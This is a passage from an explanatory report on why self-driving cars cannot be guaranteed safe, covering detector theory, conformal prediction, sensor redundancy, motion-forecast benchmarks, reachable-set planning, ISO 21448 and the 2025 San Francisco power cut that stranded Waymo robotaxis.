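- The family has limited complexity, in the sense that there is a largest number of inputs that it can label in every possible way (a finite "VC dimension").
- There is no upper limit on how many different inputs its classifiers can accept as familiar.

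The second condition is striking because it normally makes ordinary learning possible. Standard neural networks generally meet it.

The task is learnable in some cases. When familiar and unfamiliar data don't overlap, fully connected networks (a basic type) can learn it if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital cameras technically meet this condition, but that offers little reassurance because the number of possible images is so large. For a two-megapixel colour image with 256 levels per channel, that number has more than 14 million digits. Another positive result covers a finite number of familiar distributions. The task is then learnable exactly when a single classifier can come close to the best possible result both on the familiar data and on every kind of unfamiliar data that may accompany them. This favours cases where the unfamiliar objects look clearly different,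 and Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

These theorems rule out a general guarantee, but they don't show that detectors work badly on actual streets. A developer may still build one that flags most strange objects. A car can also avoid an object without identifying it, since a cluster of lidar points in the lane is reason enough to brake. That is enough when the object stands still, but when it moves, the car also has to predict where it will go. In the Tempe crash, the software detected an unknown object but didn't predict that it would cross the road.

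### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that puts a margin of error around the output of any model, with a guarantee about how often the truth will fall inside.

Suppose a developer has recordings of 999 pedestrians that were not used to train the network, and knows each pedestrian's true position. The developer compares the network's estimates with the true positions and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. If the 990th error is 0.8 metres, the car draws a circle of that radius around its estimate for the next pedestrian. The circle will contain the true position with a probability of at least 99 per cent. In general, with n recordings and an accepted failure rate α, the developer uses the error ranked (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the radius. The guarantee holds however poor the network is, but a poor network produces large circles.

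It assumes only that the new pedestrian is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that shuffling the old and new cases together would not change their probabilities. The new case is then as likely as any other to have the largest error. The assumption can fail when the car moves to a new city, when the first snow of winter falls, or when a software update makes the car approach people differently.

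The guarantee also holds only on average across all cases. If 2 per cent of encounters happen at night in the rain, the circles could miss the pedestrian's actual position in 40 per cent of those and still contain it 99 per cent of the time overall. Developers can calibrate separately for conditions such as rain, but only if they have thought to separate them and have recorded them often enough. The method also draws circles only around pedestrians the software has detected, so anyone it misses has no circle.

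Even when conformal prediction works as intended, it only bounds the probability that an estimate is wrong by more than the stated margin. With a failure rate of 1 per cent, a fleet that passed 100,000 pedestrians a day would misjudge the positions of about 1,000 of them by more than that margin. Most of those errors would do no harm, but conformal prediction alone can't identify the ones that would.

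### Do redundant sensors solve the problem?

The strongest counterargument is that a car has several kinds of sensor, which are unlikely to fail together. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for at most one accident per billion hours from causes such as sensing mistakes. Testing that directly would take more than a billion hours of driving, so they propose building three subsystems on different technologies and letting the majority decide whether a situation is dangerous.

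The combined system then misses a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it. Let p be the highest chance that any one subsystem misses a danger in an hour. If the failures are independent, a given pair fails together with probability at most p². To allow for some dependence, the paper multiplies this by a factor c. There are three pairs, so the chance of a miss is at most 3cp². The same reasoning applies to ghosts, which gives a total of at most

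6cp².

If c is 1, the system can meet the target even if each subsystem fails about once in 77,000 hours. A developer can check that rate by testing each subsystem separately on about 100,000 hours of recordings. This greatly reduces the testing needed, but the reduction depends almost entirely on c staying small.

Suppose a car has two subsystems that each fail 3 times in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, they fail together about once in a billion hours. But if one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both, joint failures occur about 3 times in 10 million hours, which is over 300 times as often. Improving the subsystems also helps less, because halving each one's failure rate cuts independent joint failures to a quarter but only halves those with a shared cause.

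Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give reasons to expect that different types of sensor will rarely make the same mistake. Bad weather affects cameras but not radar, while stray metal objects confuse radar but not cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but they argue that the errors differ because cameras tend to miss objects while lidar detects objects that aren't there. This is doubtful, because fog also shortens lidar's range and thins out its points, as Possenti and colleagues report, which can make it miss a distant pedestrian just as a camera does. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues have a partial answer: a car in heavy fog will already be driving slowly, which helps as long as the car recognises the conditions.

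Other work also casts doubt on whether sensors' errors are independent. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) distinguishes hardware and software faults from cases where working equipment isn't good enough for the situation. Engineers can often isolate components so that a fault in one doesn't spread to another. When working equipment isn't good enough, using different kinds of sensor reduces the shared causes of failure but doesn't eliminate them. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) examined networks that viewed three-dimensional handwritten digits from different directions, and found that even different sources of data don't ensure independent errors. Recognizing digits is very different from perceiving traffic, and the paper calls its results preliminary, but they are a reason not to assume independence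 without evidence.

How the car combines its sensors also matters. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) notes that sensors with overlapping views are redundant but not independent if the car needs all of them to build one picture of the world. It recommends separate channels, each able to keep the car driving safely if the other fails. Uber's car in Tempe had lidar, radar and cameras, but more sensors would not have fixed the software they all fed, which kept discarding Herzberg's tracking history.

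Occlusion is the clearest example of sensors failing together. A parked van that hides a child from the camera will usually also hide the child from the lidar and radar on the same roof or bumper. Adding sensors to the car helps only if they have a different angle of view, and the car's width limits how different that angle can be.

Finally, testing the subsystems separately can't show that c is small. In 100,000 hours, a developer would expect about three failures of each subsystem in the example. Even if one failure in a hundred were shared, the expected number of joint failures would be only 0.03, so the test would almost certainly show none. The first joint failure would take more than 3 million hours to appear, on average.

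## Why can it not foresee what other people will do?

Even a car that correctly located everyone around it would still have to estimate where they will be when it arrives. It does this with a motion forecaster, usually a neural network. *Mode-as-Sequence* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical design. The network takes in a map, stored as line segments with labels for the traffic rules that apply, and the recent track of each road user, which records position, speed, heading, size and type. For each road user, it outputs several possible paths, each with a confidence score. For a car nearing a junction, these might be straight on with a score of 0.6, right with 0.3 and left with 0.1.

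The vehicle needs to predict several possible paths for another driver because a single best guess can be absurd. If half the drivers at a T-junction turn left and half turn right, the path with the smallest average squared error runs straight ahead into the wall.

### How accurate are the forecasts?

Researchers compare forecasters on public recordings such as the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which has more than 500,000 segments of city driving. In Waymo's *Motion Prediction* challenge, the forecaster receives one second of movement and has to predict the next eight seconds for up to eight road users. In the *Interaction Prediction* challenge, it has to predict the joint movements of two road users who affect each other. Waymo isn't running formal challenges in 2026, but the leaderboards on its *Challenges* page remain open.

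The basic score is displacement error, the distance in metres between a predicted position and the true one. If yₜ is the true position at time step t, and ŷₜᵏ is the position on the k-th predicted path, then

minADE = minₖ (1/T) Σₜ ‖yₜ − ŷₜᵏ‖.

This is the average error along the predicted path closest to the true one. The corresponding error at the last time step is minFDE. A forecast counts as a miss if none of its paths ends close enough to the true position. In the interaction challenge, the same joint path must place both road users within 3 metres sideways and 6 metres lengthwise of their true positions after eight seconds. Waymo halves these limits for anyone who starts at less than 1.4 m/s, a walking pace.

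Zhou and colleagues report these results for their own forecasters. Each forecast has six paths, and the scores are averaged over horizons of three, five and eight seconds. The last row is a simple baseline from Waymo.

| Task | Average error (minADE) | Final error (minFDE) | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One road user | 0.53 m | 1.08 m | 12% |
| Joint forecast | 0.77 m | 1.69 m | 38% |
| Joint forecast, baseline | 1.91 m | 5.03 m | 78% |

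The forecaster in the middle row won Waymo's 2025 interaction challenge, and its closest rivals missed about 42 per cent. Joint forecasts are harder partly because a forecast fails if either path is wrong, and partly because Waymo picked these pairs for their interesting behaviour.

An average error of half a metre is a generous score because it counts only the best of six predicted paths, which nobody can identify until afterwards. Suppose a driver turns right, and the forecast has one right turn that is half a metre off and five paths straight on. The minADE is half a metre whether the right turn had a confidence of 0.9 or 0.01, although a planner would treat those two forecasts very differently. The limits for a miss are also generous. A forecast that a pedestrian will stay at the kerb can avoid being counted as a miss at eight seconds even if she is nearly 3 metres into the road by then.

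Waymo also uses the confidence scores only to rank the paths and doesn't require them to add up to 1. A high place on the leaderboard therefore doesn't show that a path given a 10 per cent chance is taken one time in ten.

### Why forecasts go wrong

Some of the prediction error comes from intentions that the car can't observe. A driver may know she is about to turn but not have signalled. The angle of her front wheels or a slight drop in speed may still show that she is going to turn, so better sensing and more data can reduce this part of the error.

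Some choices can't be foreseen because people haven't made them yet. A man at the kerb may be waiting to see whether a gap opens in traffic before he decides to cross, and no sensor can detect a decision he hasn't made. At best, the vehicle's forecasting system can assign sensible probabilities to his crossing and to his staying put.

People also break rules. Map and traffic rules are very useful for predicting what most drivers will do, which is why forecasters use them, but they are misleading when someone runs a red light or crosses the road where there is no crossing. Uber's software in Tempe predicted that a bicycle would travel along its lane, but Herzberg was pushing hers across it.

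The hardest problem is that people react to the car, so acting on a forecast changes what they do. Suppose a self-driving car and an oncoming van approach a gap between parked cars that is wide enough for only one of them. If the software predicts that the van will wait, the car drives on, and the van driver sees this and waits. If the software predicts that the van will come through, the car stops and the van comes through. In both cases the forecast comes true because the car acted on it, so a record of correct forecasts wouldn't show which one was better founded. But if the software predicts that the van will wait and the van driver predicts that the car will wait, both enter the gap.

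Recorded data can't fully show how people would react. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025) points out that every scene in the dataset includes the path of the Waymo vehicle that recorded it. The people nearby were responding to what that vehicle did, so the recording can't show what they would have done if it had pushed in or braked.

Tests of planning software often have the same limitation. *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) presents a planner that works from sampled forecasts and tests it in a simulator where the other road users follow their recorded paths. If the planner brakes where the original driver didn't, the simulated car behind may drive into it. If the planner pulls out in front of someone, that driver won't brake to make room or speed up to close the gap. The collision rate from such a test could therefore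 be too high or too low.

### Rare behaviour

A developer can't leave a pedestrian's possible path out of the forecast just because it is unlikely. Suppose one pedestrian in 10,000 steps out in front of an approaching car. A system that always predicted that pedestrians would stay put would be right 99.99 per cent of the time. But a fleet that passes a million pedestrians a day would meet 100 who step out. Most of them may do so far enough ahead for the car to stop. If only one in 100 steps out too close, and the car hasn't slowed beforehand, the fleet hits somebody every day.

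The usual scores hardly register such an omission, which adds only 0.01 of a percentage point to a miss rate of 12 per cent. The Brier score is better in principle because it takes the stated probability into account. *Foresight in Motion* (2025) gives it as (1 − p)², where p is the probability assigned to the best forecast, so confidence in the wrong path is penalised heavily. Even so, the average Brier score of a forecaster that gives stepping out its true chance of 1 in 10,000 differs by only one part in a hundred million from that of a forecaster that gives it no chance.

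The network is also trained on recorded scenes that each show only one outcome, although several were possible. Zhou and colleagues explain that the standard method corrects only the predicted path closest to this outcome and gives the others little guidance. The network then tends to produce near-copies of the likeliest path. The researchers instead generate the paths in order, each depending on the ones before it, and reward the earliest path that matches the recorded outcome while pushing later ones towards alternatives. In their comparison on validation data, this cut the miss rate from 15.4 to 14.6 per cent but slightly increased displacement errors.

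That adds variety, but six paths still cannot cover everything a person might do once in 10,000 times. The data also contain few examples of such rare behaviour. If each of 500,000 segments had one pedestrian at a kerb, and pedestrians stepped out at the rate assumed above, the network would learn from about 50 examples of someone stepping out.

Larger models may help, since a model trained on text and images from far outside driving might learn that a ball rolling into the street often has a child behind it. *Enhanced Motion Forecasting with Plug-and-Play Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) adds a model of that kind to existing forecasters and evaluates the result with the usual measures: displacement error, miss rate and a precision score averaged over Waymo's categories of movement. The precision score gives some weight to less common behaviour, because the U-turn category counts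 as much as the one for driving straight. But the categories describe the shape of a path, and none is reserved for dangerous or illegal behaviour.

The gap between the 2025 winner and Waymo's baseline shows that average accuracy has clearly improved, but these averages don't show whether forecasts of rare behaviour have improved as much. World models, which learn to generate how a whole scene will unfold, also need a separate check for rare behaviour, because a model can produce very realistic traffic in which people step into the road far too rarely.

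### Planning for everything people could do

A developer who doesn't trust forecasts can make the car avoid everywhere others could physically reach. Engineers call the states a person could be in by a given time the reachable set.

In *Set-Based Prediction of Pedestrians in Urban Environments Considering Formalized Traffic Rules*, Koschi, Pek and colleagues calculate where a pedestrian could be after a given time. They assume a maximum acceleration a and a maximum speed. Until someone starting from rest could have reached the maximum speed, they can be anywhere within ½at² of the starting point after t seconds. After that, the radius grows at the maximum speed. The default limits are 0.6 m/s² and 2 m/s, the speed at which walking turns into running. The table compares these with limits of 3 m/s² and 4 m/s, chosen for this report to represent a running child, and adds 0.35 metres for the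 person's body in both cases.

| Time ahead | Radius for a walker | Radius for a runner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.7 m | 1.9 m |
| 2 s | 1.6 m | 5.7 m |
| 3 s | 3.1 m | 9.7 m |
| 5 s | 7.0 m | 17.7 m |
| 8 s | 13.0 m | 29.7 m |

After five seconds, a single pedestrian who started at the kerb could be anywhere across the width of a seven-metre road. A planner that needed a path free of all those possible positions five seconds ahead would have none.

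The car can delay its decision and keep approaching as long as it can still stop, updating the region the pedestrian could reach as it goes. At 30 mph, with the braking assumed in earlier sections, it has to decide 19.5 metres away, and its front would reach the pedestrian about 1.5 seconds later. By then a walker could be 1 metre into the road and a runner 3.5 metres, so possible runners on both kerbs could block the whole road. At 10 mph a runner could get only about 1.4 metres into the road, so the car could pass, but it would have to drive that slowly past everyone who might run.

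The choice of limits therefore determines how the car drives. Koschi and colleagues tested their limits on recordings of 11 walking pedestrians, and the predicted regions always contained the pedestrians' true positions. This supports the limits for people who are walking. If someone exceeds a limit, for example by running, the software raises it only afterward.

Assuming that people follow traffic rules further shrinks the regions they may occupy. The software assumes, for instance, that pedestrians stay off the road where they have no right to cross, but drops that assumption for anyone who is already in the road or can no longer stop in time. *SPOT*, CommonRoad's tool for such predictions, does the same for other road users. Dropping an assumption enlarges a person's region and leaves the car less space to drive in.

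Researchers disagree about how much this approach slows a car down. *Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* (2025) criticises worst-case methods as overly conservative. In *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, Koschi and Althoff (2020) reported that their prediction method, which they tried on a BMW test car in real traffic, doesn't make a car drive too cautiously. Both can be right, because Koschi and Althoff consider only behaviour that their version of the traffic rules allows. They argue that a guarantee under legal assumptions is better than none, but acknowledge that if people behave differently, the car may be unable to avoid a collision for which it is responsible.

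*SanDRA* (2025) applies the method to a large language model that makes driving decisions. A separate check computes reachable sets and keeps a fail-safe manoeuvre ready, so safety doesn't depend on the language model's judgement, though it still depends on other people following the assumed rules.

### The frozen robot

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) examines why robots that try to keep clear of everyone struggle to cross crowded spaces. Once the crowd is complex enough, the planner finds every path forward unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless and possibly dangerous detours. Other researchers had blamed uncertainty about where each person will be, because the area each person might occupy grows until these areas fill the room. They had therefore tried to predict each person's movements more precisely.

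Trautman and Krause argued that the precision of the robot's predictions has little to do with the problem. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman (2013) considers a robot that knows exactly where each person will walk and treats those paths as fixed. The robot has to fit its own path into the remaining space. As more people enter a room of fixed size, their paths use up that space, and even the best remaining route gets worse without limit. A few people walking shoulder to shoulder are enough to force the robot around them.

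People cross crowded rooms all the time because they make way for one another. A free path opens only when somebody starts to walk and the others adjust, so a planner that treats everyone else's path as fixed can't find it.

The remedy is to predict the robot and the people together. Trautman starts with a separate probability distribution over each one's path and multiplies these by a factor for every pair, at each moment, of the form

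1 − α exp(−d²/(2h²)),

where d is the distance between the two, h sets how far the effect extends and α is just below 1. The factor is close to zero when two paths nearly touch and close to 1 when they are far apart. Joint futures in which everybody gives way a little become the most probable, and the robot follows its own part of the likeliest one.

In Trautman's model, the robot plans for people to cooperate but drops that assumption as evidence builds that a particular person isn't moving aside. He rejects the simpler assumption that everyone will give way, which would make the robot "obnoxious" and potentially dangerous.

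He tested this over 488 runs in a busy cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology, where overhead cameras tracked the diners. At close to one person per square metre, the best cooperative version did about as well as a human steering the robot by remote control. A planner without cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often.

For cars, the result supports forecasting road users' movements jointly, and it explains why a car that waits for a guaranteed gap may never merge. But a slow cafeteria robot can test whether someone will move aside and stop if they don't, while a car at 30 mph has to find out from at least 19.5 metres away. Counting on cooperation also replaces one assumption about people with another, which fails when a driver is looking at a phone.

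### Planning with a limit on risk

Between ignoring unlikely behaviour and planning for all of it, a developer can set a limit on the probability of a collision. The planner then looks for the plan that makes the best progress while satisfying

P(collision) ≤ ε,

where ε is the accepted risk. One way to check a plan is to draw many possible futures from the forecaster and count how many end in a collision. This takes a lot of samples. If 1,000 futures contain no collision, the most a statistician can say with 95 per cent confidence is that the forecaster puts the risk below about 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 in a million.

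More computing can fix that, but not a wrong forecast. Suppose a car passing pedestrians at full speed would hit anyone who stepped out, and the developer accepts a risk of 1 in 100,000 per pedestrian. The forecaster puts the chance of stepping out at 1 in a million, so the planner keeps the car at full speed. If the true chance is 1 in 10,000, a million passes will lead to about 100 collisions, compared with the 10 the developer accepted and the one the forecaster predicted.

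Any other estimate in the calculation can introduce the same weakness. For the hidden left turn, Shetty and colleagues assume that one in 1,490 conflicts leads to a collision, since drivers usually brake or swerve in time. If the true figure were one in 745, a car that kept exactly to their limit would crash twice as often as intended.

A stricter limit gives some protection against bad forecasts. With ε at 1 in 10 million, the planner in the example would slow the car down from full speed. But it would also slow down for the 9,999 pedestrians in 10,000 who were never going to step out, and as ε approaches zero, the car drives more and more as though every pedestrian might.

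## Why can developers not list every dangerous situation in advance?

A forecaster can't give sensible odds on behaviour that its developers never considered, and the same problem applies to much more than how other people behave. Engineers call an environment an open context if nobody can fully list its possible situations at design time. A street is an open context because it can contain anything that people can build, drop, carry or wear. Chess is a closed context because its rules define every piece and legal position.

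Narrowing the ODD only partly helps. A developer can exclude snow or fast roads because the car can check for them. Excluding "anything strange" would require the car to recognise everything strange, which no detector can guarantee in general. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, add that a driverless car has to enforce its own limits, so it needs an acceptably safe response when an unforeseen event suddenly pushes it outside its ODD.

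### From an uncertain world to an uncertain claim

In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte and colleagues describe Burton and Herd's three sources of uncertainty (the environment, the observations and the system) as a chain. The chain ends in assurance uncertainty, Burton and Herd's term for uncertainty about how much confidence a safety claim deserves.

Suppose a car has stopped for pedestrians in all of 1,000 tests. The developer knows that result, but how well it predicts next year's driving depends on whether the pedestrians in the tests resemble the ones the car will meet. Nolte and colleagues treat uncertainty about that resemblance as a form of residual risk.

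They also argue that much of the difficulty does not come from machine learning. In their worked example, a pedestrian is about to step out from between parked vehicles, and the engineers did not specify that hidden areas might contain people. A program written entirely by hand would have the same gap. Machine learning adds other problems, such as unrepresentative training data, outputs that change sharply after a slight change in the input, and models too complex for engineers to follow.

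More transparent software would not solve the problem, but in practice the difficulty of foreseeing dangerous situations is hard to separate from the difficulty of understanding the software. An engineer can read a hand-written rule and notice that it ignores hidden areas, whereas a gap in millions of training images may go unnoticed until a car fails.

### The long tail

Rare events matter because there are so many kinds of them. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of rare event, and a car meets each kind once in 10 million miles on average. No single kind seems worth much of an engineer's time, but the car meets one of them every 1,000 miles on average. Engineers call this pattern the long tail, after the shape of a graph that ranks events from the most common to the rarest.

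Koopman and Widen collected examples from real streets. One robotaxi followed a long bus with a pivot in the middle, tracked its front half, ignored its back half and drove into the bus. Others dragged downed power lines and barrier tape along the street, and one got stuck in wet concrete. Police in Austin described Waymos that failed to recognise funeral processions, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarises an investigation by the magazine Fast Company.

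Testing reveals the more common situations in the tail first. After 50 million miles, a developer would expect to have met more than 99 per cent of the 10,000 kinds above. If there were also 100,000 rarer kinds, each met once in 10 billion miles, the same testing would reveal only about 500 of them. Yet a fleet driving a million miles a day would meet about ten of these rarer events daily. Most might be harmless, but the developer couldn't know in advance which ones, and fixing problems as they appeared would make slower and slower progress.

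### Estimating what is still missing

A developer can estimate how often new kinds of event will appear without knowing what they are. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is

P(next event is of a new kind) ≈ n₁/N,

where N is the number of events logged so far and n₁ is the number of kinds that appear in the log exactly once.

Suppose a company has logged 10,000 surprises, meaning events its engineers hadn't planned for, and 400 of them are of kinds seen only once. The chance that the next surprise is of a new kind is about 400/10,000, or 4 per cent. This is because each of those 400 would have been new to somebody who had seen the other 9,999, and the next surprise should be new about as often as the logged ones were. If the fleet has a surprise every 1,000 miles, it will meet a new kind about every 25,000 miles.

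The estimate doesn't give the number of unseen kinds. There could be about 400 that each account for one surprise in 10,000, or about 400,000 that each account for one in 10 million. Logging another 10,000 surprises would cut the chance that the next one is a new kind to about 1.5 per cent in the first case, but would hardly change it in the second. The number of kinds seen exactly twice helps to distinguish the two cases, since it would be about 200 in the first and close to zero in the second. Neither the estimate nor this count measures how dangerous the unseen kinds are.

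The calculation also assumes that surprises occur independently, that the mix of surprises does not change, and that engineers sort them into categories consistently. A team that files an escaped ostrich under "animal on the road" will get a lower figure than a team that gives ostriches their own category.

The assumption about the mix fails in a new city or season. A log from Phoenix in summer contains no snowbanks, no salt crust on the sensors and no cyclists swerving round ice. In a northern city in January, these might be among the most common surprises, and the share of new kinds could be 30 per cent instead of 4. The developer could not predict this from the Phoenix log, and has to drive in the new conditions to collect a new one before knowing what the surprises are.

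### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. They occur because the equipment isn't good enough for the situation or because the specification left something out. The standard groups scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they make the car behave hazardously. The examples in this table are hypothetical.

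| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Low sun hides a red light from the camera, and engineers haven't yet fixed the problem | The car ahead brakes, and the car slows in time |
| Unknown | A mirrored lorry reflects an empty road, and nobody has tested one | A parade float blocks the lane, nobody has tested one, and the car would stop correctly |

Engineers aim to shrink the unknown hazardous area. They first have to discover a scenario, which makes it known. They can then make the scenario no longer hazardous by improving the car or excluding the scenario from the ODD.

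Engineers can search for dangerous situations by building a catalogue of scenarios, starting with general descriptions and then choosing exact values. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer, 2023) gives the example of a vehicle driving through a city at 20 to 60 km/h while a pedestrian crosses at 2 to 6 km/h. A description like this with ten adjustable quantities, each with ten possible values, would produce 10 billion exact scenarios. Simulating them all at one per second on each of 1,000 computers would take about 116 days, and the catalogue would contain many other descriptions.

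Developers therefore choose which scenarios to run. Birkemeyer and colleagues reviewed 159 articles on how to choose them. Some methods rebuild scenarios from recorded traffic, and others search for values that make the car fail, combine building blocks systematically, or rely on experts. The researchers concluded that the resulting scenarios didn't meet the standard's requirements. They covered only work published before 2023, so newer methods may do better, but one of their objections, that the real world can't be modeled completely, applies to any method.

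Road testing can reveal things that nobody thought to put in a catalogue or simulator, but it is slow and expensive, so developers would like to replace it. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* compared proposals for reducing road testing and found that none could fully replace it. ISO 21448 also requires developers to keep monitoring their cars after release, partly to check their estimate of the risk.

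### Why nobody can show that the unknown hazardous area is empty

A developer would need a complete list of hazardous scenarios to show that no unknown ones remain, and no such list exists for an open context. Birkemeyer and colleagues note that the standard doesn't even provide a way to measure the size of the set of hazardous scenarios. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that the standard requires developers only to evaluate the risk from known scenarios explicitly and use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. Such testing can support a limit on how often the car fails, but no number of test miles can distinguish a car that never fails from one that fails extremely rarely.

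Passing one scenario also doesn't prove that a car would pass a similar one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that developers may tune a car to pass its tests, and they call the argument that a car will handle untested scenarios because it handled the tested ones weak at best. A car might give way to 1,000 simulated cyclists and then misjudge one carrying a ladder.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also argue against relying on simulators, because a simulator that is accurate for one driving policy (the part of the software that chooses manoeuvres) may miss dangers in another. Suppose engineers find that the simulated and real crash probabilities for their current policy differ by less than one in a billion. They then write a new policy that, with a probability of one in 100 million, makes an odd move that confuses human drivers and leads to a crash. The old policy never made that move, so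 the comparison never tested whether simulated drivers respond to it as real people do. The simulator could therefore miss this danger, even though it is ten times as large as the one-in-a-billion margin.

The argument proves that a simulator that is accurate for one policy isn't necessarily accurate for another. It doesn't show that simulators are usually wrong, and they may well stay accurate after a small software change. Simulators are still very useful for finding faults, because engineers can investigate a simulated crash on a test track. A simulated success is harder to confirm, because the simulator may have left out something that would have caused a crash.

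### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) explained that its cars treat such a junction as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. In some cases, a car also requests confirmation from a remote assistant before proceeding.

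According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company had introduced these confirmation checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. On the day of the power cut, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, with few problems in the first hours. But at about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above the usual level, replies slowed, and some cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

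A modest overload can cause long delays. Suppose a team of assistants can answer 20 requests a minute. If 25 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by five a minute, and after half an hour 150 cars are waiting and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to reach an assistant. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, according to The Voice of San Francisco. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another, so assistants might have had to release them in a particular order. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage also knocked out mobile networks, which cars need for remote help, but Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests.

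Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymos drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Waymo says that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that over 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, says that people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases.

Fortune (2025) reported that some cars stopped in the middle of an intersection and forced other drivers to swerve around them. According to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a stationary Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and firefighters at the burning substation had to move another one out of the way. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The filing lists delays and obstructions, not collisions. A company could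 have kept a promise to cause no accidents that evening and still have delayed an ambulance.

Waymo called the circumstances "a novel challenge", while Smith called them "unusual – but still foreseeable". Smith's argument is stronger. Koopman and Widen had asked in 2024 what would happen to robotaxis if an earthquake cut power to traffic lights or disrupted communications. They raised the question because an overloaded mobile network had already stranded a group of robotaxis.

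Even so, a catalogue of scenarios for a single car could easily have missed the problem. A single car tested at one dark junction would have crossed successfully, as cars did thousands of times that day. The danger came from the combination of a large fleet, a long outage and a shared team of assistants. Combinations are much harder to list than individual conditions, because 1,000 conditions can form almost 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three. The power cut also violated the Good-Turing estimate's assumption that events are independent, because one fire caused hundreds of related events in a single evening.

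Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so cars there have more information and ask for confirmation less often. SFCTA reported that the company had increased training for its hotline staff and created a system for handling the most urgent problems first. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo wouldn't disclose its ratio of remote assistants to cars or say when it would increase capacity, so outsiders can't judge how large an emergency it could now handle.

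These changes address dark junctions, but later problems were different. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that Waymos caught in holiday gridlock ran out of battery power and blocked traffic for hours. On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded streets in the city. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* reports that one car blocked a flooded intersection and another was disabled elsewhere, although Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand.

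### People also meet the unexpected

Human drivers don't have a complete list of dangerous situations either. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that people also make every type of mistake found in their collection of robotaxi incidents. Nobody refuses a learner a licence for never having seen a mirrored lorry, so it would be unreasonable to ban an ADS only because its developers can't foresee everything.

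This is a good reply to anyone who demands perfection, but it doesn't support a guarantee, since human drivers can't offer one. New situations also affect a fleet differently. When a thousand human drivers reach dark junctions, each makes a separate judgement and some will be poor, whereas a thousand cars with the same software may all make the same poor judgement, or all wait for the same team. Recovery can be harder too. GSMinfo quotes a police officer in Austin as saying that problems with Waymos don't always occur but are much more difficult to deal with than problems with human drivers. However, one correction to shared software can reach every car, while each human driver has to learn separately.

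Developers hope that general reasoning models will make cars less dependent on lists of dangerous situations. The models' broad training may give them useful information about funeral processions or wet concrete, even if no test car has encountered either. Some, called vision-language-action models, turn camera images and language directly into driving plans.

Developers still have to choose which scenarios to test such a model in. *When and How Severely* (2026) measured how much sensor noise a driving model could tolerate in six kinds of scenario, and found that a single limit for all six was needlessly strict for four of them. It also points out that two disturbances can produce the same average error in the car's path but different risks, if one causes severe failures more often. Developers therefore can't rely on one overall score and have to measure performance in each scenario, which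 leaves out any scenario that nobody has thought of.

Waymo's cars in San Francisco already had the right rule for a junction where the traffic lights were out. They stopped because the company wanted a person to confirm some of their decisions. Better reasoning might have reduced the number of confirmation requests, but a reasoning model would have kept those cars moving only if Waymo had trusted it enough to drop the confirmation. To justify that trust, Waymo would have needed evidence of how the model behaves in rare situations.

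## Can a mathematical proof provide the guarantee?

A developer who can't foresee every situation could still define a rule for careful driving and prove that a car following it never causes a crash. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the model by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, makes the strongest claim of this kind, that a car can avoid ever being part of the cause of a crash. RSS is therefore a test case for the promise that a car will never cause an accident by breaking a stated rule.

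### Five rules and a proper response

RSS begins with five rules that any driving instructor would recognise:

1. Don't run into the back of another vehicle.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on right of way, because it is for others to give.
4. Take care where you can't see well.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing a different one, do so.

Under the third rule, a car with a green light must still brake for a vehicle stuck in the junction, if it has room to stop.

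A word like "recklessly" is too vague to use in a proof, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues express the rules as distances. They define a safe lengthwise distance and a safe sideways distance for every pair of vehicles. The situation is dangerous only when the vehicles are too close in both directions. Two cars side by side in neighbouring lanes are too close lengthwise but not sideways, so the situation is not dangerous until one drifts too close to the other.

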